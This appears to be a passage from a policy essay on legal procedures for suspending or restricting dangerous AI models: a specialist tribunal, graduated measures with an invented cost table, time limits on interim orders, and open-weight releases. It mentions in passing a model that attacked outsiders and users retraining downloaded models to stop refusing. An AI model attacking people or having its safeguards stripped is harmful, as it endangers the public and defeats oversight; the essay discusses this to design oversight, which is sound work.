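| Part 10 | A public prosecutor with the Director's consent | The Court of Appeal | Either side, to the Supreme Court on a point of law |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, with or without an alert | The Commission | The developer, to the EU courts |
| White House accord | The company's own auditor | The company | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The same Secretary | The developer, to the Secretary and then a federal appeals court |

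### A tribunal that can run its own tests

Only the English scheme in the table has a judge decide before the final step. Any lasting restriction on an AI model needs the same separation, but an ordinary court would struggle with the evidence. A judge needs no special training to assess whether an accomplice is lying, but deciding whether a jailbreak that works on easy tasks would also work on hard ones requires someone who knows how to test it.

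A judge could chair a specialist tribunal, alongside two technical members with no recent ties to a developer. The tribunal should be able to order new tests, since these will often settle a dispute faster than a hearing. A government laboratory such as CAISI could run the tests, but it should not decide the case if it belongs to the department that wants the restriction.

Delay hurts whichever side has to go to the tribunal. Under the EU rules and the Kill Switch bill, the government acts and the developer must then persuade a court to undo the order. If the court takes two months, the model is unavailable for two months, even if the government's evidence is worthless. If officials instead had to apply to the tribunal to keep a restriction in force, delay would count against them, and they would have to organise their evidence at the start.

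Both sides should be able to appeal on points of law. The tribunal should also hear from major users, such as hospitals, about how and when to impose a restriction, but their need for a model is not evidence that it is safe.

### Measures short of suspension

An English judge can hold a charged person in custody or release them on bail, with or without conditions such as a curfew or the surrender of a passport. Officials have a similar range of options for a model.

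**Closer monitoring** means reviewing more conversations and accounts, and it barely affects ordinary users. **Limits on some functions** go further, such as blocking exploit writing or stopping a model from acting on the internet unattended. **Restricted access** limits the model to trusted users, as when Mythos 5 came back in June. **Full suspension** takes the model away from everyone. The Kill Switch bill adds two useful options, slowing a model down and moving its users to an earlier version.

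The milder measures raise the standard of proof that a full suspension should have to meet. Suppose that a model would do $100 million of harm a day if the reported danger is real, and that the measures work as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Measure | Harm prevented | Daily cost | Chance of real danger above which it beats the measure before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 20% | $0.2 million | 1% |
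| Limits on some functions | 70% | $3 million | 5.6% |
| Trusted users only | 90% | $9 million | 30% |
| Full suspension | 100% | $16 million | 70% |

The last column divides the extra cost of each measure by the extra harm it would prevent. For instance, moving from trusted-user access to full suspension costs another $7 million a day and prevents another $10 million of harm if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real is above 70%.

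An official who compared full suspension only with doing nothing would suspend the model whenever the chance that it was unsafe exceeded 16%. At 20%, suspension would save an average of $4 million a day after costs, but limiting the risky functions would save $11 million.

This assumes that officials know how well each measure works, and they may not on the first day. An untested filter might prevent 70% of the harm or almost none. If the possible harm is very large, officials can reasonably suspend the model until someone has tested the filter, and then switch to that milder measure.

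### Why a short suspension needs less proof

Length alone does not explain why a short suspension seems to need less proof than a permanent withdrawal. If the harm a dangerous model would do and the loss from suspending it are the same each day, both grow in proportion to the length of the suspension, so the probability of danger needed to justify it is the same for a day as for a year.

The better reason is that officials can learn more during a suspension. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and five days of testing would show whether it is. Permanently withdrawing the model on the first day would remove a safe model in four cases out of five. Suspending it would deprive users of it for five days in those cases. Once the model is suspended, waiting for better evidence no longer exposes the public to the danger, so nobody needs to make the lasting decision on weak evidence.

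This argument works only if someone runs the tests and the suspension then ends. In English law, a charged person normally goes free if prosecutors have not applied to the Court of Appeal within the 42 days allowed for custody. That is too long for a model, because 42 days is three-quarters of the time between OpenAI's public launch of GPT-5.6 and its release of Astra.

An official's order should instead lapse after seven days unless the tribunal extends it. For that first week, the official should need only reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger. To extend the order, the tribunal could require a "serious and substantiated concern", the standard in Article 93, based on tests done since the order was made. The order should last no more than 28 days in total unless the government has applied for a lasting restriction. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 and returned it to use within 19 days,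 so four weeks should normally be enough.

The EU's interim power, by contrast, has no maximum period under the Implementing Regulation. Before opening a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can act urgently to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight. This is awkward because a developer may have followed every rule and still have a dangerous model. The Commission could argue that leaving the danger in place also breaks the rules, but nobody should have to settle that point in the first 24 hours.

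Officials should have to send the developer their evidence with the order, including the prompts and test logs, and the tribunal should hear the developer within the week. EU law gives developers more time in less urgent cases. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. For orders to restrict or withdraw a model, the Act applies the procedural rights in an earlier product safety regulation (Springlex, 2024). That regulation normally gives a company ten working days to respond before an order is made, or a prompt hearing afterwards if the matter is urgent.

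Some of the evidence will be secret. The EU lets named outside lawyers and experts see unredacted documents, provided they do not share the contents, even with the developer that hired them. A similar arrangement would have let somebody on Anthropic's side examine whatever the National Security Agency found in June.

### Weights that anyone can download

None of these measures works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy, and no order will reach every copy. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

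A regulator could still order the developer to take down the official files and order cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would cut casual use considerably, since few people can run a frontier model on their own machines. But it would do little against a criminal group or hostile government that already had a copy.

The Kill Switch bill largely doesn't address this problem. It covers companies that operate a model, offer it through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only published weights could fall outside the bill. However, the Secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release their weights.

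The first clearance therefore has to be much stricter for a downloadable model, because reopening it later cannot undo a mistake. The assessor should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Developers could also be required to offer a model only as a hosted service for its first few months, so that it can still be restricted if problems emerge before the weights are published. Researchers and small companies that rely on open models would wait longer for them, but this is a small drawback if the model could help someone make a weapon.

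Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what restricting a closed model can achieve. AISI's tests suggest that they soon catch up at hacking, so restricting a closed model because it helps hackers may gain only a few months. That can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

### Dependent users, other countries and short product lives

Hospitals that rely on a model need something to switch to. The Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary consider whether to require developers to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Regulators could go further by making developers keep an older cleared model ready and by letting hospitals keep limited access as trusted users. Anthropic already uses a backup model on a small scale, with Opus 4.8 answering the requests that Fable 5's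 new classifier blocks.

A more difficult problem is that countries will disagree. If the EU withdrew a model that gives dangerous medical advice, it would protect European patients well, even if Americans kept using the model. But a European withdrawal would do much less to stop criminals from using a model for cyberattacks, because someone in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. Authorities should therefore at least share their test logs quickly so others can check the results. They should not have to copy each other's decisions, since one country may have good reasons to accept a risk that another rejects.

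A developer could also retire the disputed model before the proceedings end, release a successor with the same fault, and argue that the case is over. The tribunal should be able to continue and to apply its decision to later models, unless the developer shows that the fault is gone. An honest developer would not find this hard. Anthropic, for example, could cite the AISI tests in which Mythos 5.1 hardly ever repeated Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders.

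### One application or several

The English limit of one application encourages prosecutors to wait for stronger evidence. That delay may do little harm in an old murder case, but a dangerous model could do harm every day. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance after three more months of testing. If it could apply only once, it might well wait, and the public would be exposed to the model for those three months.

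The limit should therefore not apply to lasting restrictions on a model. A developer still needs protection from officials who keep bringing the same complaint, so the gatekeeper should accept only applications that include evidence the tribunal has not yet considered. The tribunal should then judge the old and new evidence together, so that a regulator cannot repeat a test until it gets a bad result and present that result alone.

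A version of the English limit does make sense for interim suspensions. Without one, a government could suspend a model for seven days, let the order lapse, and issue another on the same evidence, keeping the model off the market indefinitely without ever proving anything. Officials should get one suspension for each body of evidence. If they use it before they are ready, they can still apply to the tribunal, but once the suspension lapses, the model stays in use until they win.
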